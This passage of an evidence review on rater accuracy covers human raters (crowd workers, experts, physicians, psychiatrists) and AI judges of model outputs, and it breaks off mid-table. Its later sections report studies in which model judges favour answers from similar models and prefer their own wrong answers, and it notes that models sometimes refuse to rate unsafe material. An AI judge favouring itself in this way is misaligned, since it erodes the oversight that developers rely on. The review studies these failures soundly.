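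Most people in these studies could see a difference between AI faces and real ones, but many reversed the labels and consistently called the AI faces real. Object recognition ability predicted who got the labels the right way round. People who rate text could make a similar mistake. A rater may always notice that one answer is more polished but usually be wrong about whether it is better. That rater would have a strongly negative sensitivity score, whereas a rater who noticed no difference would score near zero.

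*Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, suggests a larger role for face recognition. The study tested 36 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. They outperformed a typical sample by 15% at telling AI faces from real ones, but outperformed 89 motivated, better-performing volunteers by only 7%. Motivation may explain part of the difference between those two figures, though the volunteers may also have been more able than the typical sample.

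Super-recognisers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the volunteers on average. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen volunteer about 65% of the time. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) also reports a large overlap between the groups, with some volunteers outscoring some super-recognisers. The researchers had screened out faces with visible flaws, and people with average face recognition did only slightly better than chance.

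Dunn and colleagues found that people who were better at recognising faces were also better at spotting AI ones. Chow and colleagues found the same relation, but not after they took object recognition into account. These findings need not conflict, since super-recognisers may owe their advantage to being good at recognising objects of all kinds. But they were also more sensitive to how unusually average the AI faces looked, which could be a skill specific to faces. Testing super-recognisers on object recognition as well could help to separate these explanations.

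All of this evidence concerns the perception of images. Someone who checks a medical summary has to read it, remember what the source said and follow an argument. Intelligence did not help people spot AI faces, but it could easily matter more for that kind of work.

### Cognitive tests and crowd work

Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues tried to use general tests of mental ability to predict how well people would do at a range of small online jobs. In *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, they gave 24 people eight standard cognitive tests and eight typical crowd tasks, which included classifying birds, judging which of two buildings was taller, correcting sentences, solving riddles and deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative.

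People's average score on the tests correlated at 0.89 with their average score on the tasks. This is weaker evidence of a general skill than it may seem. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each test or task, so the averages can correlate closely even when the individual tests and tasks do not. If eight tests and eight tasks all correlated with one another at only 0.30, the two averages would still correlate at 0.77.

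Goncalves and colleagues had much weaker results when predicting scores on individual tasks. They fitted a statistical model to 23 people at a time and used it to predict the scores of the person left out. The predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.35 on average. The correlation was above 0.5 for classifying birds and judging sentiment, while the model's errors were largest for correcting sentences and comparing the heights of buildings. None of the 24 people was a native English speaker, so some of the apparent general ability may have been their command of English, which several of the tests and tasks required.

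The study whose task most resembles rating AI text is *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, by Samimi, Ravana and colleagues. It had 154 crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and compared their judgements with an expert's. The workers judged pages in batches of four and answered ten vocabulary questions after each batch. Vocabulary scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the accuracy of the judgements. Workers agreed with the expert on 76% of pages in batches where they answered nine or ten vocabulary questions correctly, and on 62% in the other batches.

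Four judgements are a very noisy measure of accuracy, so the relation between the underlying abilities may be stronger than 0.32. But carelessness could make the relation look stronger than it is, because anyone who guessed would do badly on both the vocabulary test and the pages. Samimi and colleagues discarded 81 of the 400 batches because the worker had three or fewer vocabulary questions right, but a random guesser would get at least four right about 22% of the time. If all 81 discarded batches were guesses, about 23 other guessed batches would have stayed in the data.

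The workers who claimed to know the most about a topic were right 60% of the time, less often than those who claimed to know the least, so asking workers how much they knew could not replace testing them.

Cognitive tests can still help with assigning work. In *CrowdCog*, Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) used quick online tests to decide which of four tasks to offer 574 crowd workers. The tasks were classifying, counting, transcribing and judging sentiment. Matching people to tasks this way raised performance by 5% to 20% compared with assigning tasks at random or without regard to ability.

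An improvement over random assignment does not show whether the skill is general. A matching system could improve the results either by giving most of the work to people who are best at everything or by giving each person the tasks they do best. To tell these apart, the employer could compare the matching system with one that gave every task to the workers with the highest overall test scores. If matching did no better, there would be little reason to test workers separately for each task.

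A more direct approach is to predict someone's accuracy on a new task from their record on earlier ones. *Cognition-based Task Routing* (Feldman and Bernstein, 2014) compared predictions from cognitive tests, from earlier tasks and from both. Its preliminary results suggested that cognitive tests improved the predictions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes a statistical model that estimates workers' accuracy from their performance on other tasks. The model's developers tested it on simulated data and existing records of crowd work, but did not use it to assign live tasks.

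The survey also cites research in which people with more open and conscientious personalities judged relevance more accurately. Conscientious people may read more carefully, in which case part of their advantage would come from consistently making more effort.

### Good judges of personality and good lie detectors

Psychologists have spent decades looking for the "good judge", someone who is unusually accurate about other people. Hall, Back and colleagues combined five studies in which people judged strangers' personalities from first impressions. One measure of accuracy was whether a judge could tell which strangers had more of a given trait, such as who was more outgoing. The other was whether the judge could tell which traits were strongest in a given stranger, such as whether someone was more outgoing than conscientious.

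The two kinds of accuracy were only weakly related. Accuracy about one trait was also barely related to accuracy about another, so someone who could tell which strangers were outgoing might be no better than others at telling which were conscientious. Hall and colleagues concluded that these were distinct abilities. Noise may explain some of the weak correlations, since judges have little information when they form first impressions of strangers.

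Raters of AI outputs face a similar pair of tasks. They may compare different outputs on one quality, such as when they rank ten summaries by accuracy, or compare qualities within one output, such as when they decide whether a summary is stronger on accuracy or on clarity. An employer should not assume that someone who does the first task well will also do the second well.

The evidence of lasting differences is even weaker for lie detection. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, combined 247 samples of people who judged whether strangers were telling the truth. After removing the variation that luck would produce, they estimated that the standard deviation in people's ability to detect lies was less than one percentage point. Even at a full point, the most able of 40 people would typically be only about two points better than average. The highest scorers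 in these studies did no better than expected from luck alone.

People differed more in how readily they believed others than in how well they could tell lies from truth. If raters of AI outputs also differ mainly in leniency, the lenient ones could score well on two tasks simply because most answers in both are good, and this could be mistaken for a shared skill. An employer can avoid this mistake by comparing raters' sensitivity, meaning how well they distinguish good answers from bad ones, instead of the percentage they get right.

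The results for lie detection may be too pessimistic a guide to rating AI outputs. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that people classified about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Strangers' statements may contain so few usable clues that even a skilled judge has little chance to do better. A careful, knowledgeable rater has much more evidence when a medical summary gives the wrong dose, because the rater can compare the summary with its source.

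## Whether expertise makes raters more accurate

An employer that cannot count on a general rating skill can look for raters with relevant expertise instead. Three kinds of expertise could help, each with different judgements. Knowledge of the subject should help raters decide whether a claim is true and notice when something important is missing. Practice at rating should help them apply guidelines consistently and use a scale sensibly. Familiarity with AI output should help them spot patterns common in it, such as stock phrases and invented references.

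Few people have all three kinds of expertise. A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot might catch a wrong dose but not suspect that the model made up a journal article. Someone who has rated chatbot answers for five years might catch the fake article but miss the wrong dose. Most studies compare groups that differ in several kinds of expertise at once, and often in motivation too, so it is seldom clear which kind of expertise caused a difference in accuracy.

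### Knowledge of the subject

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge an AI system's answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The team's AI developer noticed that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons about the array.

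The scientists overlooked some errors too. The researchers sorted the errors into 20 types and showed the list to ten more scientists, who then noticed invented details and faulty citations they had missed at first. A careful person with no scientific training could find many faulty citations by looking them up. The study was small and did not measure how many errors each person caught, so it does not show how much subject knowledge improves accuracy.

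In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do without such knowledge. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted errors in some. The gold labels came from an earlier project in which experts labelled the tables in two steps.

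Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those that used a number from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in their instructions. In one table the figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly, far fewer than if they had all guessed. Each kind of error appeared in very few tables, so the exact percentages may depend on those tables.

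An employer could let ordinary raters do most of this checking and save specialists for items that depend on a difficult concept. In his thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) concluded that having non-experts check an AI's labels could greatly reduce the need for experts, even with specialised material like these emissions tables.

### Familiarity with AI writing

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on familiarity. The study used 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half under the same titles. Raters labelled each article as human-written or AI-written, said how confident they were, and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which articles they had got wrong.

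On the first batch, five freelancers who often used AI for writing tasks caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the human ones. Four other people, who never used AI or used it only for other purposes, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%. From those averages, sensitivity was about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others, who could hardly tell AI articles from human ones. The others were nearly as confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

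But the researchers chose most of the experts for their accuracy. Of the five people they started with, only one did well, a freelancer who edited AI-written text every day. They then recruited ten people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the original group had mislabelled. Those who got at least four right went on to the rest of the batch. They had to get at least 54 of the 60 right to join the first expert, and four of the ten did.

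A group selected this way was bound to have a high average on the first batch. Six of the ten candidates failed, so the right background does not guarantee high accuracy, although some may have been unlucky on the five-article test. Frequent AI use was not enough either, since one of the four weaker raters used it daily, though not for writing. Two others in that group worked as writers, so experience with prose was not enough by itself. The study is too small to separate the effect of editing AI text from the talents of people who take up such work. When people judged faces, as described earlier, experience with AI did not predict accuracy.

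The later batches are a fairer test because the researchers did not use them to select anyone. The table shows, for each AI model, the share of its articles that each expert caught. For two batches, the researchers tried to disguise the AI's style.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, disguised | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
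| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |

The experts caught an average of 94% of the AI articles in the second batch and 95% in the third, so their early success was not luck. Expert 3 fell from 93% to 17% when o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, wrote the articles. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. The other four experts remained accurate. An employer could not have predicted the drop from Expert 3's record on the first 180 articles, and could have found the problem only by adding gold items from the new model.

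Expert 2 did worst on articles by Claude. This expert relied heavily on words that AI models overuse and had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. But three other experts who had never used Claude detected at least 97% of its articles, so experience with a particular model was not essential.

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. The experts looked for different clues, such as an article's flow, its names or how natural its quotations sounded, so they seldom made the same mistake. An employer would lose this advantage by hiring five people who all relied on the same clue.

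These models date from 2024, so we cannot tell from the results how well the same people would recognise the work of current ones. The task also differs from ordinary rating, because someone can know that an AI wrote an article without knowing whether the article is accurate or well written.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Four labelling studies from 2026 compare people with different amounts of training. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues) studies labels for opinions in restaurant reviews, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues) collects labels for hate speech. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean) uses political texts, and *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues) looks at evaluative language in TED talks.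 People wrote nearly all of this material, but the judgements resemble those that raters make about AI text.

| Study | What people judged | Who judged | Source of gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donhauser and colleagues | What German reviewers liked or disliked about a restaurant | One PhD student, other students, crowd workers | Two experienced raters |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants | Six crowd workers, one domain expert | Majority vote of the crowd workers |
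| Nakamura and colleagues | Political texts from 14 earlier studies, for example whether they concerned taxes | Three PhD students, 165 crowd workers | None |
| Imamovic and colleagues | Whether a sentence expressed an evaluation, and of what kind | 24 linguistics students | One senior researcher |

In the restaurant study, expertise helped more on the harder task. Donhauser and colleagues measured the raters indirectly, by training AI models on each group's labels and comparing the models' output with the gold labels, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the easier task, raters chose a category, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. Models trained on the expert's labels scored at most 1.3 points higher than models trained on the crowd's. In the harder task, raters also had to mark the exact words naming what was being judged, and the expert's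 advantage grew to 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. For each sentence, the crowd and student labels came from a majority vote of three people, while the expert worked alone.

On the easier task, crowd workers agreed with one another more than students did, with F1 scores of 79 and 63. Two students had misread the guidelines and marked a category as neutral whenever a review didn't mention it, which accounts for much of the students' low score. On the harder task, agreement fell to 32 among crowd workers and 50 among students. Most people in both groups had little or no labelling experience.

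The "expert", a PhD student, also had experience with these particular reviews, having helped to prepare their original labels. This time the student kept 1,333, revised 92 and removed 10. The two people who wrote the gold labels had meanwhile refined the guidelines on questions such as whether job titles count as part of a restaurant's service, and the expert followed the updated version. A crowd worker who marks "friendly waiter" where the gold label is "waiter" has understood the review but is still marked wrong. Some of the expert's advantage on the harder task may come from knowing these conventions. This practice is useful to an employer with fixed guidelines, but it might help little under another employer's.

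### Whether experts look accurate because experts wrote the key

The restaurant study doesn't show how much the experts' scores depended on an answer key written by people like themselves. Hakimi and colleagues' study gives some evidence, because its key came from the crowd. Six crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled the comments. A domain expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and matched the majority on 88.3% of them. Where the crowd had been unanimous, the expert agreed on 96.3%.

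The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more (average kappa 0.65) than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). By Kurvers and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that the expert was more accurate than a typical worker, unless the workers shared many mistakes. The expert did not help make the answer key, so sharing the habits of the key's author cannot explain the result. But the result covers only one expert and 120 comments, and the two kappas come from different sets of comments. The study also cannot show whether the expert or the majority was right on the 14 comments where they differed.

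Imamovic and colleagues' study shows how much raters' measured accuracy can depend on the person who writes the answer key. In talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well about which sentences were evaluative, with a kappa above 0.5. When the researchers added the senior researcher's labels to the comparison, agreement on those talks was among the lowest of the 11 subjects. The researchers suggest that the students shared an inaccurate idea of what counts as evaluative. But only two students labelled each talk and one person wrote the key, so the senior researcher may have been the one with the unusual reading. They disagreed, for example, about the sentence "We have knowledge", which the senior researcher and one student thought expressed an evaluation and the other student took as a plain statement of fact.

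Nakamura and colleagues avoided the problem by not treating anyone's labels as correct. Three PhD students in political science, who were also the researchers, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The crowd workers labelled 20 texts from a study, half of them chosen because they were especially contentious. Crowd workers agreed with the PhD students less than the PhD students agreed with one another. Training in politics may have helped the students, but they had also prepared the definitions that everyone used. They probably understood better than the crowd what those definitions meant, and had more reason to pay attention.

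More specialised knowledge made no visible difference. Five scholars with expertise in the relevant topics labelled some of the texts from two of the studies, and Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent sign that these specialists disagreed with the PhD students more than the students disagreed among themselves. If the specialists had noticed many things that the students missed, the two groups' labels should have differed more.

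Better instructions had a larger effect. When three PhD students labelled whether leaders' advisers had discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the same three people reached 0.64 on the same texts. A different group might improve less, because these three may have remembered some texts and had thought about the difficult cases while writing the new rules. Hakimi and colleagues also found low agreement, with a kappa of only 0.175, in a pilot that asked for a single overall judgement. They then split the judgement into two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, and alpha in the main study was 0.43. An employer that sees crowd workers struggle should therefore check its guidelines before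 replacing the workers with experts.

### What specialists and general readers prefer

With preference labels, it can be even harder to tell who is right. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 writers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Each rater saw pairs of short literary passages in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, separately, the one closer to the author's style.

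When the AI had only instructions and examples to work from, trained writers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. The study's odds ratios imply that trained writers chose the AI's passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. Trained writers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers.

Which group looked inaccurate would again depend on who wrote the answer key. The writers agreed with each other more than the readers did, but that doesn't show which group was right, because people who took similar courses may have learned to like the same things. The writers had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own. A developer might want the writers' preferences for a tool for novelists and the readers' preferences for a product that has to please the general public.

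The trained writers may also have been reacting to signs of AI authorship. They were less likely to choose a passage from the first version of the AI if a commercial detector rated it as more likely to be AI-written. General readers' choices were much less related to the detector's ratings. The researchers then trained a model on each author's complete works, which removed many of the clichés and other signs of AI writing. The trained writers chose this model's passage 58% of the time, and the general readers chose it 70% of the time.

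*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same narrowing in majority votes. The gap between how often experts and lay readers favoured the AI's writing fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. So the two groups' tastes may differ less than the first comparison suggests. Much of the disagreement was about a style of AI prose that trained writers dislike and general readers do not mind.

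Employers should be careful when comparing specialists with general readers on one model's output, because the difference in accuracy may shrink when the next model writes differently, even if neither group has changed.

### When experts disagree with one another

Physicians also disagree about AI outputs, even though medicine has more settled facts than literature. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, uses physicians' labels to check whether a chatbot's answers to health questions meet written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 labels from 186 physicians. They cite OpenAI's finding that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. By their own count, which evidently uses a different measure, physicians split on 22.5% of cases.

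Physicians decided that a criterion was met 77% of the time, so by chance two physicians would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Nearly all cases had only two physicians, so the observed disagreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. The physicians agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but many of one physician's labels would still be counted wrong if another's were used as the answer key.

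Differences in leniency between physicians explained very little of the variation in labels. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how readily physicians said "met". Removing the labels of seven outlying physicians hardly changed the rate of disagreement. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, because two of them could each approve 77% of answers but approve quite different ones, and one could be right far more often.

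Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less when a case fell within their own specialty, and found no effect. The dataset does not name each physician's specialty, so they inferred it from the cases the physician had labelled, which is unreliable. A more basic problem with using disagreement to look for expertise is that expertise can itself cause disagreement. If a heart specialist notices a dangerous omission that a family doctor misses, the two disagree because the specialist is more accurate.

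When a question left out important information or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as for questions without any uncertainty. The odds did not rise when the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that even a well-informed doctor could not be sure of the answer. Writing clearer questions may therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

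Experts disagree more in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities related to safety and helpfulness. All three used the same scoring guide, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. For each quality, the researchers estimated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers rather than between the psychiatrists. The shares ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

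The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most serious, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They disagreed partly because some scored more harshly than others, with average scores differing by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. An employer could adjust for a psychiatrist who is consistently harsh. But interviews suggested that they also had different ideas of good care. One approach put immediate safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and a third paid particular attention to the person's culture. Each approach was coherent, and psychiatrists who faithfully applied different ones could still give the same answer very different scores.

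Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is in the profession. But other clinicians show a similar lack of agreement. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed mental health clinicians rated simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. The clinicians chose the same rating, out of four options, 48% of the time when judging how well the chatbot had detected risk and 36% of the time when judging whether it had responded appropriately.

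An employer that screened raters against one psychiatrist's labels would partly select for that psychiatrist's approach. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores does not solve this, because the average may describe an answer that none of them would recommend. The employer could instead choose an approach and write it into the guidelines, or keep separate labels for each approach. It could still use ordinary gold labels where all three agree, such as when a chatbot makes a false claim about a medicine.

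### Scepticism about AI

A rater's attitude to AI may also matter, even when the task has a definite right answer. Beck and colleagues had answers to six questions about AI and automation from 1,230 of the 2,784 workers in their emissions experiment, collected a week earlier in a survey that seemed unrelated. Workers who were more sceptical of AI checked the figures more accurately, and attitude predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity. The relation remained after the researchers controlled for those characteristics and for time spent on the task.

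Sceptics did better because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of their advantage may have come from a greater readiness to say "wrong". That readiness helped in this experiment because four of the seven scored tables came with a wrong figure. Someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything.

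Suppose a sceptical rater rejects 75% of wrong figures and 30% of correct ones, while a trusting rater rejects 65% and 20%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.2. On the experiment's mix of tables, the sceptic would be right about 73% of the time and the trusting rater 71%. If few figures were wrong, the trusting rater would be right more often, just as Carla's readiness to flag reduced her accuracy most when few answers were bad. Beck and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity, so their results don't show whether sceptics were better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

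The researchers measured attitudes and did not assign them, so something else about the sceptics, such as a better understanding of how AI systems fail, could explain their accuracy. Greater effort is a less likely explanation. Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%, and they were no more accurate than the rest, though this was a weak test of effort.

The experiment also tested whether seeing an AI's mistakes early would make workers more careful. Some workers first saw three wrong figures, while others saw three correct ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how many errors they caught in later tables.

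## Similarity between rater and model, and AI models as raters

Some raters are more similar than others to the model whose outputs they judge. A person may have similar knowledge or a similar writing style, and an AI rater may have been trained on much of the same data. This similarity might make raters more accurate, because they can follow the model's reasoning and recognise correct answers that would look odd to an outsider. It might also make them less accurate, because they may have learned the same falsehoods and so overlook the model's errors.

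AI models are the easiest raters to test because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and record which ones it gets wrong.

### Measuring similarity by shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call two models similar if they give the same answers more often than their accuracy would predict. Their formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

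similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about four. Each question has three wrong options, so they would choose the same wrong one on about 1.3 of those four. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80 questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Models with unrelated mistakes score 0, and models that always give the same answer score 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models that lean slightly different ways do not count as opposites.

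Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects twice, once as multiple choice and once as free response. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine model judges then marked the free-response answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because capable models resemble capable judges and also give more correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. They were weaker for the four largest judges (0.35 to 0.45) than for the five smaller ones (0.60 to 0.65). The study cannot show that similarity caused the higher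 scores, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

### Whether a favourable judge is less accurate

A judge can favour a similar model without judging it less accurately. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and passes the model's answer only if the two answers match. The judge and the model are each right on 80 of 100 questions, as before. The table shows the results for different sets of shared mistakes.

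| How the judge's 20 mistakes relate to the model's | Similarity | Answers passed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 65 | 16 | 1 | 83 |
| Ten on the same questions, with different wrong answers | 0.13 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Ten on the same questions, with the same wrong answers | 0.42 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| All identical | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

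A judge that repeats ten of the model's mistakes scores it 15 points higher than a judge with unrelated mistakes, but is only about 3 points less accurate. It rejects fewer right answers and accepts more wrong ones, so both expectations are partly correct. The most accurate judge here misses many of the same questions as the model but gives different wrong answers. Real judges can also reason about the answer they are judging, so they may do better than this simple matching rule.

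Even a judge that is fairly accurate about every model can rank models wrongly if it grades some more leniently than others. For example, the judge in the third row would score this model 15 points higher than an equally good but unrelated one.

Goel and colleagues' main results are about scores, not the accuracy of individual verdicts, but one of their examples suggests that a judge can pass too many wrong answers from a similar model. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If each model was right just as often when answering in its own words, the judge must have passed at least 30 wrong answers in every 100 from Qwen2.5-7B and at least 16 in every 100 from Llama-3.1-70B. One judge and two models are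 too few to show how common the problem is.

Model judges do not seem especially accurate about machine-written text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared model judges with human raters on 20 datasets. The model judges agreed with the human raters more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text. But the two kinds of text involved different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

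A judge from another company may be less independent than it appears. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

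Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where they were less similar to the smaller model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A developer may therefore learn more from a rater whose knowledge differs from the model's, even if the rater is no more accurate.

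### When a model judges its own answers

A model is most similar to itself, and many model judges prefer their own answers. This self-preference is a bias only if those answers are not better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written which answer. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

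Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses that answer in all 96. In the other four, it wrongly chooses its own answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. It therefore chooses its own answer in 99.4 pairs and is correct in 96 of them, or about 97%. An employer who looked only at the 97% would miss how badly the model judges pairs in which its own answer is wrong.

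On the maths and factual questions, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own wrong answers to correct ones. They may favour their own writing, or they may make the same mistake twice. A model that has miscalculated a sum will probably reject the correct total whoever wrote it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also having the judge compare the correct answer with another model's answer containing the same mistake. If it preferred the mistaken answer just as often, authorship would not be the cause.

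In the main experiment, the judges gave their verdicts immediately. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they chose their own wrong answers less often, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often. We would expect this if many of the errors were unchecked mistakes. The judges were mostly models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Deserved self-preference is harder to identify when answers cannot be checked. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) studied summaries of news articles and used judges from several other model families to decide when a model's preference for its own summary was legitimate. If models from different families make similar mistakes, however, the panel may class a shared bias as legitimate. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they compared summaries reversed up to 97% of the preferences classed as illegitimate. *Beyond the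 Surface* (2025) also studied open-ended tasks, and tried to reduce self-preference by addressing response style and the data used in the later stages of training.

### Solving a problem and grading it

If a judge repeats its own mistakes, a developer might find good judges by testing how well models solve problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a model's accuracy as a solver and as a judge was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming. These figures are uncertain because the experiments covered only 11 models. The models also varied greatly in size, which makes high correlations easier to find. Among models of nearly equal ability, a solving test would be less useful for identifying the better judge.

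Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, looked at individual problems as well as averages. They had model judges choose the better of two answers, and separately tested whether each judge could solve the problem itself. Better solvers were again better judges on average. All the judges became about 95% accurate when given the correct answer, so not knowing it had caused most of their errors.

But the judges also chose the wrong response on between 15% and 35% of the problems they had solved correctly, where random guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues found that the models became worse at solving problems when they were asked to judge answers instead. A model that would otherwise work through a maths problem from the beginning may, as a judge, compare the two solutions without working out the answer itself.

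To reduce these errors, Sun and colleagues trained a small judge to solve each problem before giving its verdict, and rewarded it for both. Its average accuracy on four test sets rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. An employer can instead give the judge a reliable reference answer, if one is available. But for outputs that nobody can yet check, the judge has to rely on its own ability to solve the problem.

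### Whether the best judge on one task is the best on others

Problem-solving ability is fairly general among AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. If judging depends heavily on solving, models' skill at judging should also be partly general.

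Bavaresco and colleagues' results already pointed in that direction, although the researchers emphasised how much the judges varied. They tested 11 models on more than 70,000 items, covering qualities from grammar and toxicity to the coherence of summaries. GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.84 on one test of whether answers followed instructions and below zero on some safety data, partly because models often refused to rate unsafe material. No model was best on every quality, but GPT-4o agreed with people more closely than the weaker Command R+ in 26 of the 32 sets of results that the researchers list for their main models, equally in two and less closely in four. A good judge on one task was therefore likely to be reasonably good on many others, even if it was not the best.

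*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with 21 models, including some of the strongest available in April 2026. MT-Bench records which chatbot answers human experts preferred, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench has pairs with one answer marked as better. The table ranks six of the judges by kappa, with 1 as the best.

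| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
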